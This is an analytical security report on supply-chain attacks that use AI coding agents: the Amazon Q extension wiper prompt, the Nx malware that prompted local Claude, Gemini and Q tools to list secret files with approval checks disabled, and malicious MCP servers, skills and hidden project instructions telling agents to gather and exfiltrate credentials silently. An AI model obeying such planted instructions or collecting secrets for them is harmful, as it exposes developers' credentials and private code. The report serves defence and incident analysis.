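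AWS found that the attacker had also extracted the token for a second repository, the AWS SDK for .NET. Neither bulletin describes malicious code in that repository.

### What the inserted code was meant to do

The attacker changed the build script to replace one of the extension's files with an altered copy. This happened only when Amazon built a version for release, so tests during development would not have revealed it. When a developer opened the editor, the altered file was supposed to start the Q Developer CLI, Amazon's command-line coding agent, which AWS has since renamed Kiro CLI. JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025) describes the agent's task as wiping both the computer and the user's cloud resources.

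The attacker's code would have started the agent and given it the instruction in the place where a user's request normally goes. The agent would therefore have received an actual command, rather than mistaking data for one, as can happen when an attacker hides text in a paper, a web page or a malware sample for an AI system to come across. MITRE ATLAS makes the same distinction. PromptRiskDB's copy of its case study lists the prompt injection as direct, and PromptRiskDB also lists the case under a technique called "Deploy AI Agent".

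As with the "Summarise with AI" buttons, training a model to distrust outside text would have helped little. The inserted code also turned off the usual check, in which the developer approves each risky command. The model might still have refused such a destructive request, but none of the reports on the incident describes a test of this.

The attacker did not really need an AI system, since code that can start an agent on a developer's computer can usually delete files there too. Koi points out that an ordinary malicious extension does only what its author programmed, whereas an agent could search each machine, find whichever cloud accounts the developer used and work out how to empty them. Using an agent is also less reliable, because it must be installed and the model must follow the attacker's instructions. Matt Moore, chief technology officer of the software security company Chainguard,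 told The Stack that AI "wasn't the problem. It was the bait", and that the real failure was the handling of credentials. A month later, the Nx malware also launched AI tools that it found on developers' computers.

### Why nothing was destroyed

AWS disclosed more about the incident over several days. It first wrote in its bulletin that someone had "attempted" an unapproved change and that no end users were affected. By 25 July it acknowledged that it had distributed the malicious code with version 1.84.0, but said that a syntax error had prevented the code from running.

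Other reports contradicted this. Toulas wrote that "some" had seen the code execute without doing harm. Johnivan attributed a similar claim to users, and TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked* attributed one to researchers. The Stack reported that the faulty prompt could be seen executing on customers' machines. The cloud security company Wiz later wrote in *CodeBreach* that the attack failed because of a typo but "did execute on end users' machines". None of these accounts identifies a machine or includes a log, and some may repeat one another.

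Amazon's own entry in the US government's vulnerability database largely resolves the contradiction. NIST's *CVE-2025-8217 Detail* (2025) states that the inserted code runs when the extension starts, but that the syntax error prevents it from successfully calling the agent. A user could therefore have seen signs of the code running, as the reports claim, while the agent never received its instruction. AWS's bulletin was wrong, or at least too loosely worded, in denying that the code executed at all. But the reports of execution are not evidence that an agent started, let alone obeyed.

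Somebody planted this attack and Amazon delivered it to users' computers, but on the best available evidence it did not reach an AI system. Two incident registers make this unclear. PromptRiskDB's copy of the MITRE case study lists the launch of the agent as a step in the attack, as though it had succeeded. The AI-written summary in OECD's *Hacker Injects Destructive Commands into Amazon Q AI Coding Assistant* (2025) credits "safeguards" with preventing damage, but AWS says a fault in the attacker's code prevented it.

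The person claiming responsibility told 404 Media that the wiper was "designed to be defective", as a warning to see whether Amazon would admit to bad security, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025). AWS explained what stopped the code but not why the error was there, so the two accounts are compatible.

The attacker's claim that the code was never meant to work is plausible and has some circumstantial support, but it rests on their word. Bargury considers the attacker sophisticated, noting that they studied Amazon's build scripts, waited for a Sunday and disguised one change with the description of a genuine one. Someone that careful might be unlikely to ship broken code by accident. They also used their access to attract attention, when they could have quietly installed a way into developers' computers. But careful programmers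 make syntax errors too, and anyone who had tried to wipe strangers' computers would have an obvious reason to deny it afterwards.

Quinn also asked how AWS could know that nobody had been affected, since the agent was supposed to record its deletions in a file on the victim's computer, which Amazon could not see. According to the revised bulletin, AWS inspected the code, not its customers' machines. That is enough to show that nobody was affected if the code could never call the agent, which outsiders can check with a copy of version 1.84.0. AWS could have strengthened its case by reporting whether its servers, which the agent relies on, had received the attacker's instruction, but neither bulletin mentions such a check.

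### Why 950,000 installations is not 950,000 victims

Most coverage reported around 950,000 or nearly a million installations. SC Media, which reported more than 964,000, explains that this is the total since Amazon first listed the extension in Microsoft's marketplace. It covers every version and presumably includes people who had stopped using the extension or had installed it on several computers.

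The OECD's summary describes nearly a million users as exposed, and TechSpot's *Amazon's AI coding assistant exposed nearly 1 million users* states that Amazon distributed version 1.84.0 to nearly that many. The number who received it is not public. CyberInsider wrote that thousands of users downloaded it, but gave no source.

According to GitHub's release times, 1.84.0 was the newest version for about 31 and a half hours. The editor can update extensions automatically, so it could have installed 1.84.0 for many people in that time, but it would also have moved many of them to 1.85.0 soon afterwards. To do damage, a working version of the attack would also have needed Amazon's command-line agent, a separate program, on the user's machine. Probably far fewer than a million people therefore had a machine at risk, and there are no known victims.

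### AWS's disclosure

Quinn's main complaint was that Amazon had tried to hide the problem. The company removed version 1.84.0 from the marketplace without a security advisory or a changelog entry, and he learned of the incident from the press. The Information similarly wrote that an earlier advisory would have let customers check their computers immediately. A former AWS manager told the publication that the lack of communication was arguably a bigger mistake than the malicious code.

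AWS replied that it had "quickly mitigated an attempt to exploit a known issue" and that no customer resources were affected. According to The Information, it did not explain the delay on the record. AWS also described the update to 1.85 to journalists as "an added precaution", but in the revised bulletin it told customers to remove every copy of 1.84.0.

The criticism of the delay seems justified, because AWS could have told people to delete the tampered version even if it still needed time to establish how the attacker got in. It may not have wanted to reveal the CodeBuild weakness while other customers were exposed to it, but a warning didn't have to mention that weakness. Companies sometimes keep quiet about a flaw so that attackers can't use it before a fix is ready, but here the clean version was already available.

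The two bulletins of 25 July answered some of the critics' questions, including how the attacker got the token and which repositories were involved. The Stack published five questions that Bargury still had for AWS: when the attacker took the tokens, what permissions they carried, how long AWS's repositories had been vulnerable, what AWS had asked GitHub to delete, and how AWS had found the intrusion, so that others could run the same searches. The Stack also reported that AWS appeared to be removing pull requests and other traces of the attacker from GitHub. Removing malicious material can be justified, but it makes AWS's account harder to check.

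### What AWS changed, and what Wiz found later

AWS replaced the stolen credentials, removed the malicious code and withdrew 1.84.0. Tom's Hardware reports that on 18 July AWS also changed its guidelines for managing contributions to the extension. AWS added protections to CodeBuild against code that searches the build environment's memory, but warned that these were not a complete solution, because a build runs the contributor's code with the build environment's access. It advised customers not to build pull requests from untrusted contributors automatically, and to remove write permission from tokens that did not need it. AWS credited researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences for working with it on the CodeBuild issue.

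In January 2026, Wiz published details of a second route into AWS's repositories through CodeBuild, which it had found while following up the Q incident. Four other AWS projects did restrict automatic builds to a list of trusted contributors, but the check also accepted any account whose number contained a trusted one. Wiz used this flaw to take control of the repository for AWS's JavaScript toolkit, then stopped and reported the flaw to AWS on 25 August 2025, about a month after the Q disclosure.

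The loose comparison was not the root cause of the Q incident. AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026) lists the four affected repositories, and the Q extension's is not among them. AWS describes the errors as mistakes in those projects' settings and says, based on its logs, that nobody else had exploited them. Wiz writes only that the Q attacker abused "a similar CodeBuild issue".

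Once Wiz's code was running in the build environment, it took a powerful GitHub token from memory, as the Q attacker had done. The protection AWS added in July did not cover one of the processes that held the token. Wiz's research therefore supports AWS's explanation of how the Q attacker got in, but shows that the first fix was incomplete. AWS corrected the four lists within 48 hours and extended the memory protection in September. It has since added a CodeBuild option that requires a maintainer's approval before an outsider's pull request can trigger a build.

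## The Nx attack and its use of local AI tools, August 2025

A month after the failed attack through Amazon Q, criminals succeeded in using AI agents on other people's computers. They tampered with Nx, a free tool that programmers use to build and test large JavaScript and TypeScript projects. The malicious versions stole credentials from developers' machines. They also ran any Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q command-line tool they found and prompted it to search for files likely to contain secrets.

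Some of the AI tools followed the malware's instructions. The attack exposed thousands of private code repositories and led to a destructive break-in to one organisation's cloud account, but the AI tools contributed little to this damage. Many reports call the attack "s1ngularity", after the name of the GitHub repositories where the malware published the stolen data.

### How a title check gave up the publishing token

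The attackers got in through the project's build pipeline, as the Amazon Q attacker had. OSV's *Malicious code in nx (npm)* (2025) reproduces the Nx team's security advisory, with a detailed timeline. On 21 August 2025, the team added an automated check on pull request titles. The check inserted each title into a command, so anyone could write a title that the pipeline would run as code.

Someone pointed out the flaw on X about six hours later. The team saw the post the next afternoon and removed the check from the project's main branch within half an hour. But GitHub ran the version of the check in whichever branch a pull request targeted, and some older branches still contained it. On 24 August an attacker opened a pull request, probably against one of those branches.

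The check itself had no access to the publishing token, which is why the team had underestimated the flaw. Strumpflohner, in *S1ngularity*, the team's post-mortem, describes three conditions that together made the theft possible:

- The check ran with the project's own permissions, even on an outsider's pull request.
- Those permissions allowed changes to the repository. GitHub had made a safer setting the default for new projects in February 2023, but had not changed existing ones.
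- Other software could start the publishing workflow, which did have access to the token.

The attacker used the check to start the publishing workflow with an altered script, which sent out the npm token. The attacker then deleted traces of the intrusion, and the team discovered it only after the malicious packages appeared two days later.

Datadog Security Labs' *Case for GitHub Actions security* (2026) reports that 38% of organisations have a GitHub workflow vulnerable to this kind of code injection or to related problems with workflow triggers.

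According to Snyk's *Weaponizing AI Coding Agents for Malware* (2025), Claude Code probably wrote the faulty workflow, though neither of the Nx team's accounts mentions this. If Snyk is right, the agent made a programming mistake without being manipulated, and the team failed to catch it.

The Nx attack began on 26 August 2025 with a flaw in a workflow. Datadog Security Labs' *Learnings from recent npm supply chain compromises* (2025) correctly lists it as separate from the phishing attack on npm in September, but some accounts confuse the two. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* (2025) dates the Nx attack to mid-September and says that it began with the phishing of package maintainers. Training maintainers to spot phishing would not have protected Nx, because the attacker did not need to deceive them.

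The Nx team has since stopped using stored npm tokens to publish. A person must now approve each release and any pipeline run triggered by an outsider's pull request.

### Four hours on npm, or five

The first malicious version appeared on npm at 22:32 UTC on 26 August, and by 00:37 the attackers had published eight versions of the main package. They also tampered with seven related packages. A user reported the problem at 00:30, but nobody on the team noticed for nearly an hour and a half. npm removed the main malicious versions at 02:44.

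They were therefore available for about four hours and 12 minutes, which matches the four hours in Strumpflohner's post-mortem. The widely repeated figure of five hours and 20 minutes comes from *s1ngularity* (Kurmi, 2025), whose timeline continues until 03:52, when Nx revoked the compromised publishing access. Two of the related packages stayed online until 10:20.

Recent genuine versions of Nx carried a signed record of where the team had built them. The malicious versions lacked this record, which helped the team recognise them as fakes, but npm lets people install packages without one.

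Some victims did not use Nx in any of their projects but had Nx Console, a Visual Studio Code extension. The extension installed the latest version of Nx just to check its version number, so opening the editor was enough to run the malware. The team released a version of the extension without this check on 27 August. The extension itself was not malicious in 2025, but *Nx Console VS Code Extension Compromised* (Kurmi, 2026) describes a separate attack in May 2026 that involved a tampered version.

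Nx's popularity is a poor guide to the number of victims. Kurmi and Strumpflohner report 4 to 6 million weekly downloads or installs, which would normally mean 100,000 to 150,000 in four hours. But many projects use a specific older version, and the malware stopped immediately on Windows. It also published stolen data only if it could get a GitHub login from the machine. Other people may have run the malware without any data leaving their computers, and nobody knows how many.

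### What the ordinary code stole

The malware was an install script that copied the computer's environment variables and the npm settings file, which may contain a publishing token. It also used GitHub's command-line tool to get the user's login token. These steps did not require a language model.

The script then used the GitHub token to create a public repository in the victim's account and uploaded the stolen data to it. The data was encoded but not encrypted, so anyone who found the repository could read it. Wiz's *s1ngularity* (2025) reports that GitHub disabled these repositories at about 09:00 UTC on 27 August, after roughly eight hours. The malware also changed the victim's settings so that opening a new terminal would try to shut down the computer.

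### The request to the AI tools

Before uploading anything, the install script checked whether the machine had Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI or Amazon Q's command-line agent. It ran each one it found with the usual permission checks switched off and asked it to list the paths of files likely to hold secrets. The script itself then opened every file on the list and added its contents to the upload.

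As in the Amazon Q attack, the agent received the instruction as though it came from the user, so the model could only judge whether the request itself seemed harmful. Developers sometimes have good reasons to look for configuration files, and nothing in the request indicated that a script would publish whatever the agent found.

The attackers changed the request during the attack. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* found at least three versions. The first focused on cryptocurrency wallets and keys, while later versions asked for configuration files and other text files. One described the search as an authorised security test, and Wiz found that this wording led to refusals.

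The attackers' reason for using AI tools for this is unclear, since an ordinary script can search for file names more reliably. Wiz suggests that the AI tools offered flexibility and a better chance of avoiding detection, but notes that they also gave the malware more ways to fail. The attackers may have been experimenting. Their malware ran the tools without changing their settings, whereas some later worms also altered those of coding agents.

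### How many of the tools complied

The malware collected unusually good evidence of what the AI tools did. The code Snyk published contains fields for which tools the malware found and what each one returned, and the script uploaded these alongside the stolen credentials. Researchers with copies of the public repositories could therefore examine the agents' responses on hundreds of machines.

The security companies GitGuardian and Wiz both published counts. GitGuardian added its figures on AI tools to *The Nx s1ngularity attack inside the credential leak* (2025) on 28 August. Wiz published its analysis after the attacks had subsided, using data from more than a thousand cases.

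| | GitGuardian | Wiz |
|---|---|---|
| Had at least one of the AI tools | 33% of infected systems | About 50% of victims |
| Got a result | The tool wrote a list of files on 95 of 366 systems (26%) | The malware uploaded files in 250 cases, affecting 225 users |
| Refused | "Many", with no count | Almost a quarter of Claude interactions, with similar behaviour from Amazon Q and fewer refusals from Gemini |
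| Failed for other reasons | No separate count | Almost a quarter of Gemini interactions, and an unstated number with the other tools |
| Valid secrets in the uploaded files | No figure | Fewer than 100 |

Most of the AI tools Wiz found were Claude. About 15% of victims had Gemini, 5% had Amazon Q, and some had more than one tool.

Part of the gap between 33% and 50% may come from what the companies counted. The malware also ran in build pipelines, which are less likely than a developer's laptop to have a coding agent installed. If GitGuardian counted more pipelines among its "systems", its percentage would be lower. Neither company describes its method in enough detail to confirm this.

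Some tools explicitly declined to help collect credentials, and GitGuardian suggests that many refused. But the 271 systems without a list can't all be counted as refusals, because Wiz also found accounts that had run out of credit, broken logins and faulty configurations. Claude's option for skipping permission checks sometimes needed approval itself. Gemini often failed because its default settings restricted it to its working folder, which blocked the search whether or not the model refused.

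The two companies' success rates look similar, but they probably measure different groups. GitGuardian's 26% is a share of the systems where the malware tried to use an AI tool. Wiz writes that the AI step successfully extracted data in "under a quarter of cases", which seems to mean 250 of more than a thousand cases, including victims with no AI tool. If so, the malware uploaded files from nearly half of the victims in Wiz's sample who had a tool.

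Even when a tool followed its instructions, the result was often useless to the attackers. Many of the searches covered only the folder containing Nx, and the malware then uploaded 14 or 15 harmless files from the package. Wiz first reported that the AI activity had succeeded in "hundreds of cases". That is consistent with the later count of 250 only if uploads of files without secrets count as successes.

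### What the AI tools added

Wiz found fewer than 100 unique valid secrets in about 20,000 files that the malware uploaded through the AI step. Most were keys for AI services or cloud platforms. Wiz saw no successful theft of cryptocurrency through this step, although the first version of the prompt focused on wallets.

Wiz counted more than 2,000 verified secrets from the whole first stage of the attack, so the AI tools found less than 5% of them. GitGuardian counted just over 1,100 valid secrets, and the AI tools' share could be as high as 9% by that count.

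These percentages may understate the AI tools' contribution. Researchers can easily check whether a key for a public service is valid, but often can't test a password for a company's internal database. The percentages also give every secret equal weight, although one cloud key can do more damage than dozens of minor passwords. Neither company has reported a later break-in that began with a secret found by an AI tool.

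The ordinary code was far more important than the AI step, without which the attack would have had almost the same consequences. The malware could publish a victim's data only after it had obtained a GitHub token, so everyone whose data appeared in these repositories had lost at least a token. The attackers needed only those tokens to expose private repositories in the next stage.

Much of the coverage focused on the AI step because it was new. Google Threat Intelligence Group, which calls the malware QUIETVAULT, listed it in 2025 among malware with "novel AI capabilities" that it had seen in real operations. Kurmi calls the attack the first known case of its kind in one place and "one of the first" in another. The Amazon Q attacker had tried something similar in July, but Nx appears to be the first documented case in which criminals' malware got a victim's own coding agent to follow its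 instructions. The attackers gained little from the AI step, but it is important evidence of what attackers can do with local agents.

### Private repositories made public

On 28 August, attackers began using the stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public. They also renamed the repositories, adding five random letters to the "s1ngularity" name from the first stage. Wiz places this activity between roughly 16:00 UTC that day and 02:00 the next, and thinks a single automated program was responsible. Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem* instead says it continued for about 48 hours.

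Published totals differ because they cover different stages and dates and count different units. For example, GitGuardian counted 1,079 repositories containing stolen secrets, but described them in its summary as "compromised developer systems". In the table below, "first stage" means the publication of data from infected machines, and "second stage" means the exposure of private repositories.

| Stage | Source and date | Accounts | Repositories | Secrets |
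|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | GitGuardian, 27 August | No figure | 1,346, including 1,079 with secrets | 2,349, about half of them valid |
| First | Wiz, after 31 August | Over 1,700 users | No total | Over 2,000 |
| Second | Wiz, 28 August | Over 190 | Over 3,000 | No figure |
| Second | Wiz, 29 August | Over 400 | Over 5,500 | No figure |
| Second | GitGuardian, 29 August | No figure | 10,767, including 2,399 with secrets | 82,901, including 11,168 valid |
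| Second | Wiz, after 31 August | At least 480 | Over 6,700 | Thousands of valid credentials |

Wiz's three counts for the second stage are successive updates, so the last one replaces the others. Wiz's count for the first stage is higher than GitGuardian's, probably because it has wider coverage, since GitGuardian's data ended on the afternoon of 27 August. After npm removed the malicious packages, copies remained on some computers and could still run.

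The gap between 6,700 and 10,767 repositories is harder to explain. Kurmi reports that the attackers also copied organisations' repositories into the accounts of compromised users, and GitGuardian may have counted more of these copies. Neither company discusses the difference, so the safest estimate is that the attackers exposed between 6,700 and 10,800 repositories.

The 82,901 secrets were in the private code that the attackers later made public. The original malware did not find them on the machines it searched, so adding them to the first-stage total would make it seem much more effective than it was.

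A smaller third stage began on the evening of 31 August, when the attackers used two compromised accounts to publish more than 500 repositories belonging to one organisation.

Faster cancellation of the stolen tokens could have prevented much of the second stage. GitHub had hidden the first-stage repositories on 27 August, but Wiz found that almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked the next morning, a few hours before the second stage began. Nearly 80% still worked on the evening of 29 August. GitHub then cancelled tokens in bulk, which reduced the share to about 5%. Victims could have cancelled their own tokens earlier, but many did not know they needed to. Wiz contacted more than 50 large organisations, and most said they had not known they were affected.

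### From a stolen token to a cloud account

Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes the most serious known consequence for a single victim. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated a break-in at an unnamed organisation. An employee there had opened a code editor with Nx Console installed. The malware ran, stole the employee's GitHub token and uploaded it to a public repository.

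Someone used the token to enter the organisation's GitHub account later that day. Two days after the infection, a group that Google calls UNC6426 searched the organisation's build pipelines for secrets and found the credentials of a service account, an account that software uses to log in.

On the third day the group used this account to reach the organisation's systems on AWS, which was configured to give the GitHub pipelines temporary access without a stored password. The pipelines' role also had permission to create new roles, so the group created one with full administrator rights. The group had gone from a stolen token to control of the cloud account in less than 72 hours.

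UNC6426 then copied files from cloud storage, shut down production servers and databases, and decrypted application keys. It also made all the organisation's internal GitHub repositories public. The organisation detected the activity three days after the infection and removed the intruders quickly.

This is good evidence of serious harm, because Mandiant investigated the break-in for the victim. The victim is unnamed, so outsiders can't check the details, but the account fits what other researchers found. UNC6426 gave the exposed repositories the same kind of name as those in the second stage of the Nx attack, but Google attributes the original tampering to an "unknown threat group" and does not say it was UNC6426. The stolen tokens were public for hours, so a different group could have picked this one up.

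The evidence that AI contributed to the break-in is much weaker. Google's summary says attackers used language models to automate credential theft and move from the developer's computer to the cloud. But the detailed account says only that the malware used the AI tool on the computer to "attempt" a search, and does not report that the search found anything. Wiz's *Exploitation of s1ngularity exposed cloud keys for lateral movement*, however, says the malware used the AI tool to harvest GitHub tokens.

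The published code contradicts this, as does Wiz's own earlier analysis of the malware. The install script got the GitHub token directly from GitHub's command-line tool, whether or not the computer had an AI agent. The group then relied on a permissive cloud role and a tool built to extract secrets from pipelines. In this case, a pipeline role without permission to create administrators would have limited the damage more than monitoring AI agents for unusual searches, which Google recommends.

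## Malicious packages, skills and tool servers aimed at coding agents

The Nx malware gave coding agents instructions as soon as a developer installed it. Other attackers plant something for an agent to load later, such as a tool server, a skill or a file of project instructions. In most of these attacks ordinary code did the stealing, and several did not depend on the AI model's output, though press reports often describe them as turning AI assistants against their users.

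### Why agents trust what they load

Training makes models somewhat less likely to follow commands on a web page. But a coding agent gives more authority to the files that configure it, because the developer is supposed to have written or chosen them.

| What the attacker plants | How the agent uses it | Does the model have to obey? |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | The agent's software reads them at the start, and they can include commands to run automatically | No |
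| Project instructions, such as the CLAUDE.md file for Claude Code | The model reads them as the developer's standing wishes for the project | Yes |
| A skill | The model reads its instructions when a task calls for them, and may run code that comes with it | Yes for the instructions, but not for code that is already running |
| An MCP server | The server runs as a program, and the model reads descriptions of its tools | Yes for instructions hidden in the descriptions, but not for the server's own code |

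A skill can be just a text file. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, points out that this text may tell the agent to fetch more instructions from a web address. Unit 42 writes that nothing isolates a skill from the agent's authority, and that installing one therefore hands over complete control of the agent's identity. This is slightly overstated for a text-only skill, because the model can refuse and many agents ask before running a command.

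According to Koi, MCP servers run with the same privileges as the assistant that uses them, but companies rarely list them in their software inventories or vet their authors.

### The postmark-mcp server, September 2025

The npm package postmark-mcp let AI assistants send email through Postmark, an email service for websites and apps. Koi found that version 1.0.16 secretly copied every message to an address controlled by the package's author, who had taken Postmark's own code from GitHub, added one line and published it under the same name. Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package and had not published its MCP server on npm.

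Koi called this the first malicious MCP server seen in the real world. When the assistant used it to send an email, the server added a hidden recipient. The attack did not manipulate a model, and the same line of code in an ordinary email library would have stolen the same messages.

The Hacker News (2025) reports that the author first uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious version on 17 September. That left little time for the tool to earn developers' trust over 15 clean versions, as Koi says it did. The Hacker News also gives a total of 1,643 downloads, so Koi's widely repeated figure of 1,500 downloads a week covers nearly the package's whole download history and was not a steady rate.

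Koi also estimated that the server was copying 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day from about 300 organisations. It assumed that a fifth of the weekly downloads were in active use, each at a different organisation that sent 10 to 50 emails a day. The company admits that this is guesswork, and the estimate may be far too high because automated mirrors and security scanners also download new packages.

Neither company names a victim. Postmark said in its statement that the package was stealing users' emails, but gave no number, although it was well placed to count them because the messages went out through its service. The author deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted them, but this didn't affect copies already installed.

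### Skills on ClawHub, early 2026

OpenClaw, previously called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, is an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers as a general assistant. Its users get skills from ClawHub, a public marketplace where almost anyone could publish in early 2026. VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* reports that a publisher's GitHub account only had to be more than a week old.

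OpenSourceMalware gave the first warning, and Tom's Hardware reported its findings in *Malicious OpenClaw ‘skill’ targets crypto users on ClawHub*. Koi researcher Oren Yomtov then used his own OpenClaw assistant to help audit the whole ClawHub marketplace, according to SC Media. Koi named the main campaign ClawHavoc. Unit 42 also cites a figure from the security company Bitdefender.

| Who counted | Period | Malicious skills |
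|---|---|---|
| OpenSourceMalware | Uploaded 27–29 January | At least 14 |
| Koi | Available around 1 February | 341 of 2,857 (12%), of which 335 seemed to belong to ClawHavoc |
| Bitdefender | The first few weeks | About 17% of those it analysed |
| Researchers cited by VPN Central | By 5 February | 1,184, from 12 accounts |

The last figure is more than three times Koi's, although only a few days separate them. It may include skills that ClawHub had already removed, or repeated uploads. One account had published 677 of the 1,184. An attacker can upload the same malware under hundreds of names, so these counts are a better guide to how badly ClawHub filtered submissions than to how many people were attacking it. (Snyk separately found that 283 of 3,984 skills exposed keys or passwords, according to Digital Applied's *OpenClaw ClawHub Security* (2026). That was careless design, and those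 skills do not belong in a count of attacks.)

ClawHavoc's skills imitated real tools for finance, cryptocurrency, media and office work. According to CyberInsider, they spread Mac malware through "ClickFix", a trick that uses false set-up instructions to persuade victims to install the malware themselves. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) reports that the malware targeted browser passwords, the Mac's stored passwords, cryptocurrency keys and cloud credentials.

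Once installed, the malware did not depend on the agent. Either the user or an agent with permission to run commands could have installed it, but it is unclear how often either did. VPN Central mentions thousands of downloads, but a person could download a skill without following its set-up instructions, and nobody has confirmed how many people lost anything.

### SANDWORM_MODE, February 2026

In the SANDWORM_MODE attack, which Socket reported in February 2026, attackers tried to make coding agents collect secrets. They published 19 npm packages, many with names that misspelled those of popular packages, including Claude Code. Raj (2026) analyzes the malware stage by stage in *SANDWORM_MODE*, written for the security company Endor Labs.

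The first stage was ordinary code that stole npm publishing tokens, GitHub access tokens, environment variables and cryptocurrency wallets, and searched any password manager the developer had left unlocked on the command line. It then waited, probably to outlast the automated sandboxes that examine new packages for a minute or two.

The second stage used the stolen tokens to infect the victim's packages and uploaded the stolen data. It also added a malicious MCP server to Claude Code, Cursor, Windsurf and Continue. SC Media reports that the server offered three tools that looked like routine programming aids. Their descriptions, which the model reads but the developer normally doesn't, contained instructions to gather private keys and cloud credentials, pass them to the server and not mention doing so.

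This part of the attack relied on the agent following instructions, but in the version Raj analysed, it would have achieved little even if the agent had complied fully. The server only saved the secrets to a file on the victim's own computer, and Raj found no code in either stage that sent the file anywhere. The attackers may have planned to collect it later or may not have finished the feature. There are other signs of haste. SafeDep's *npm SANDWORM_MODE Attack* reports that the attackers apparently forgot to include the malware in one of the packages.

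SecurityWeek writes that the malware relied on prompt injection to steal keys and tokens, and Raj's conclusion refers to "active exploitation" through trusted AI processes. The code supports only the weaker claim that the attackers planted instructions for this purpose, and Raj reports no agent that followed them. The second stage also uploaded cloud credentials and login keys, so ordinary code may have taken the same secrets anyway.

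Endor Labs says its scanner flagged the packages within two to five minutes of publication, and npm has removed them all. Raj does not name any victims.

### Mini Shai-Hulud, May 2026

A worm is malware that spreads by itself, in this case by using stolen credentials to publish infected versions of more packages. Worms called Shai-Hulud infected roughly 800 npm packages in late 2025, according to SecurityWeek. A successor called Mini Shai-Hulud was active from 29 April 2026, according to Socket, as cited in heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack*.

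The worm's big success came on 11 May, when it published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes. The packages belonged to TanStack, a popular family of tools for building web applications. Within 48 hours the worm had reached 172 packages on npm and PyPI, with 403 malicious versions, according to VentureBeat. Expel's *Mini Shai Hulud* lists packages from the AI company Mistral among those affected and links the worm to TeamPCP, the group connected with Hades.

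The worm did all its stealing with ordinary code, which on build machines read secrets directly from memory. It used coding agents only to stay on the machine. It changed the settings of Claude Code and the Visual Studio Code editor so that the malware would start again whenever the developer opened the project. These settings were in the project's folder, so uninstalling the infected package did not remove them.

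The agent's model played no part in this, so a model that refused every suspicious request would not have stopped it. Malware has long used the same technique, adding itself to the list of programs that a computer starts automatically. Agent settings are a newer place to hide, and fewer developers think to check them.

Victims also had to isolate the infected machine before cancelling the stolen tokens. VentureBeat cites a finding by Wiz that the malware could otherwise wipe the user's files.

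Grafana Labs, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, is a confirmed victim of Mini Shai-Hulud. According to the company's *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), the malicious code ran on its build machines at 19:21 UTC on 11 May, about a minute after the first malicious TanStack versions appeared, and leaked credentials. The company replaced the credentials it knew had leaked but missed one.

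On 14 May someone used that credential to start copying Grafana's code repositories, and a ransom demand followed the next day. Grafana refused to pay. The intruders had taken private source code, internal operational information, and business contacts' names and email addresses. Mandiant, which audited the investigation, found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the code Grafana delivers to users. Grafana's account is strong evidence of harm, because companies rarely volunteer that they overlooked a stolen credential. But the theft began on build machines, and Grafana describes no role for AI agents.

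Hive Security counts 323 npm packages in a further attack on 19 May, which started from the AntV charting tools. It counts another 57 in the Miasma attack on 3 June. Both attacks used agent settings to stay on infected machines. The Hades packages, which contained text aimed at AI scanners, came later in June.

### TrapDoor, May 2026

The TrapDoor campaign combined ordinary theft with instructions for coding agents and, unusually, covered three registries. Socket found 34 malicious packages, with 21 on npm, seven on PyPI and six on Crates.io, the Rust registry. Their names suggested security checks for cryptocurrency wallets or utilities for AI developers. The Hacker News (2026) dates the first activity to the evening of 22 May, while Phoenix Security's *TrapDoor Supply Chain Campaign* reports an item from 19 May.

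Both report 384 versions, although Phoenix Security's own figures for the three registries add up to 351. The two totals may count different things, since Expert Insights' *TrapDoor Crypto Stealer Targets AI Developers in Coordinated Campaign* (2026) refers to "versions and artifacts". Neither total measures installations, because an attacker can publish dozens of versions of a package that nobody installs.

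The packages ran their code when a developer installed, built or first used them, depending on the registry. The code looked for cryptocurrency wallets, login keys, cloud credentials and browser data, and on npm it also checked which stolen credentials still worked. None of this involved an AI system.

The malware also planted project instructions for Cursor and Claude Code. Written in invisible characters, they told the agent to run a "security scan" that would find the developer's secrets and send them to the attacker. An agent that followed these instructions might have found something the malware's ordinary code had missed, or repeated the theft after the developer had removed the package.

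The attacker also submitted pull requests to add such files to well-known AI projects, including LangChain, Langflow and Browser Use. If a maintainer had accepted one, anyone who opened that project with a compatible agent would have loaded the instructions. Socket thinks the attacker was testing whether this would work. The Hacker News does not report that any project accepted a change.

The evidence for the agent part of TrapDoor therefore shows only that attackers planted instructions. OECD's *TrapDoor Malware Exploits AI Coding Assistants to Steal Crypto and Credentials* (2026), an AI-written entry, nevertheless classifies the campaign as an incident on the grounds that malware "hijacked" Claude and Cursor and thereby stole credentials and cryptocurrency. Socket's findings, as The Hacker News reports them, describe what the packages were built to do but identify no victim and no agent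 that followed the instructions.

### From July to November 2026

In early August a variant of Mini Shai-Hulud called ChainDrop infected more than 400 npm packages. Unit 42 reports that these packages have hundreds of millions of weekly downloads in total, including downloads of clean versions. It detected the worm running in ten separate environments and found 453 public repositories that matched the way the worm published stolen data. Those repositories belonged to only five accounts, so the repository count is a poor measure of how many people lost data. The ten detections are better evidence, but they come from the company's own products, which may have blocked some of the attempts.

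ChainDrop also changed Claude Code's settings so that starting a session ran a loader. According to Unit 42, the loader mistakenly looked for the malware in a folder where the worm had never put it, so only the Visual Studio Code route worked. Microsoft writes that activity in either program could restart the malware. Microsoft may have examined a different build or described what the attackers intended.

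TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports research by Zenity Labs on attackers who copied existing skills and later added code to steal credentials. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads. Some of those downloads probably predate the added code, and the figure does not measure how many copies were in use, so the headline's reference to "victims" is premature.

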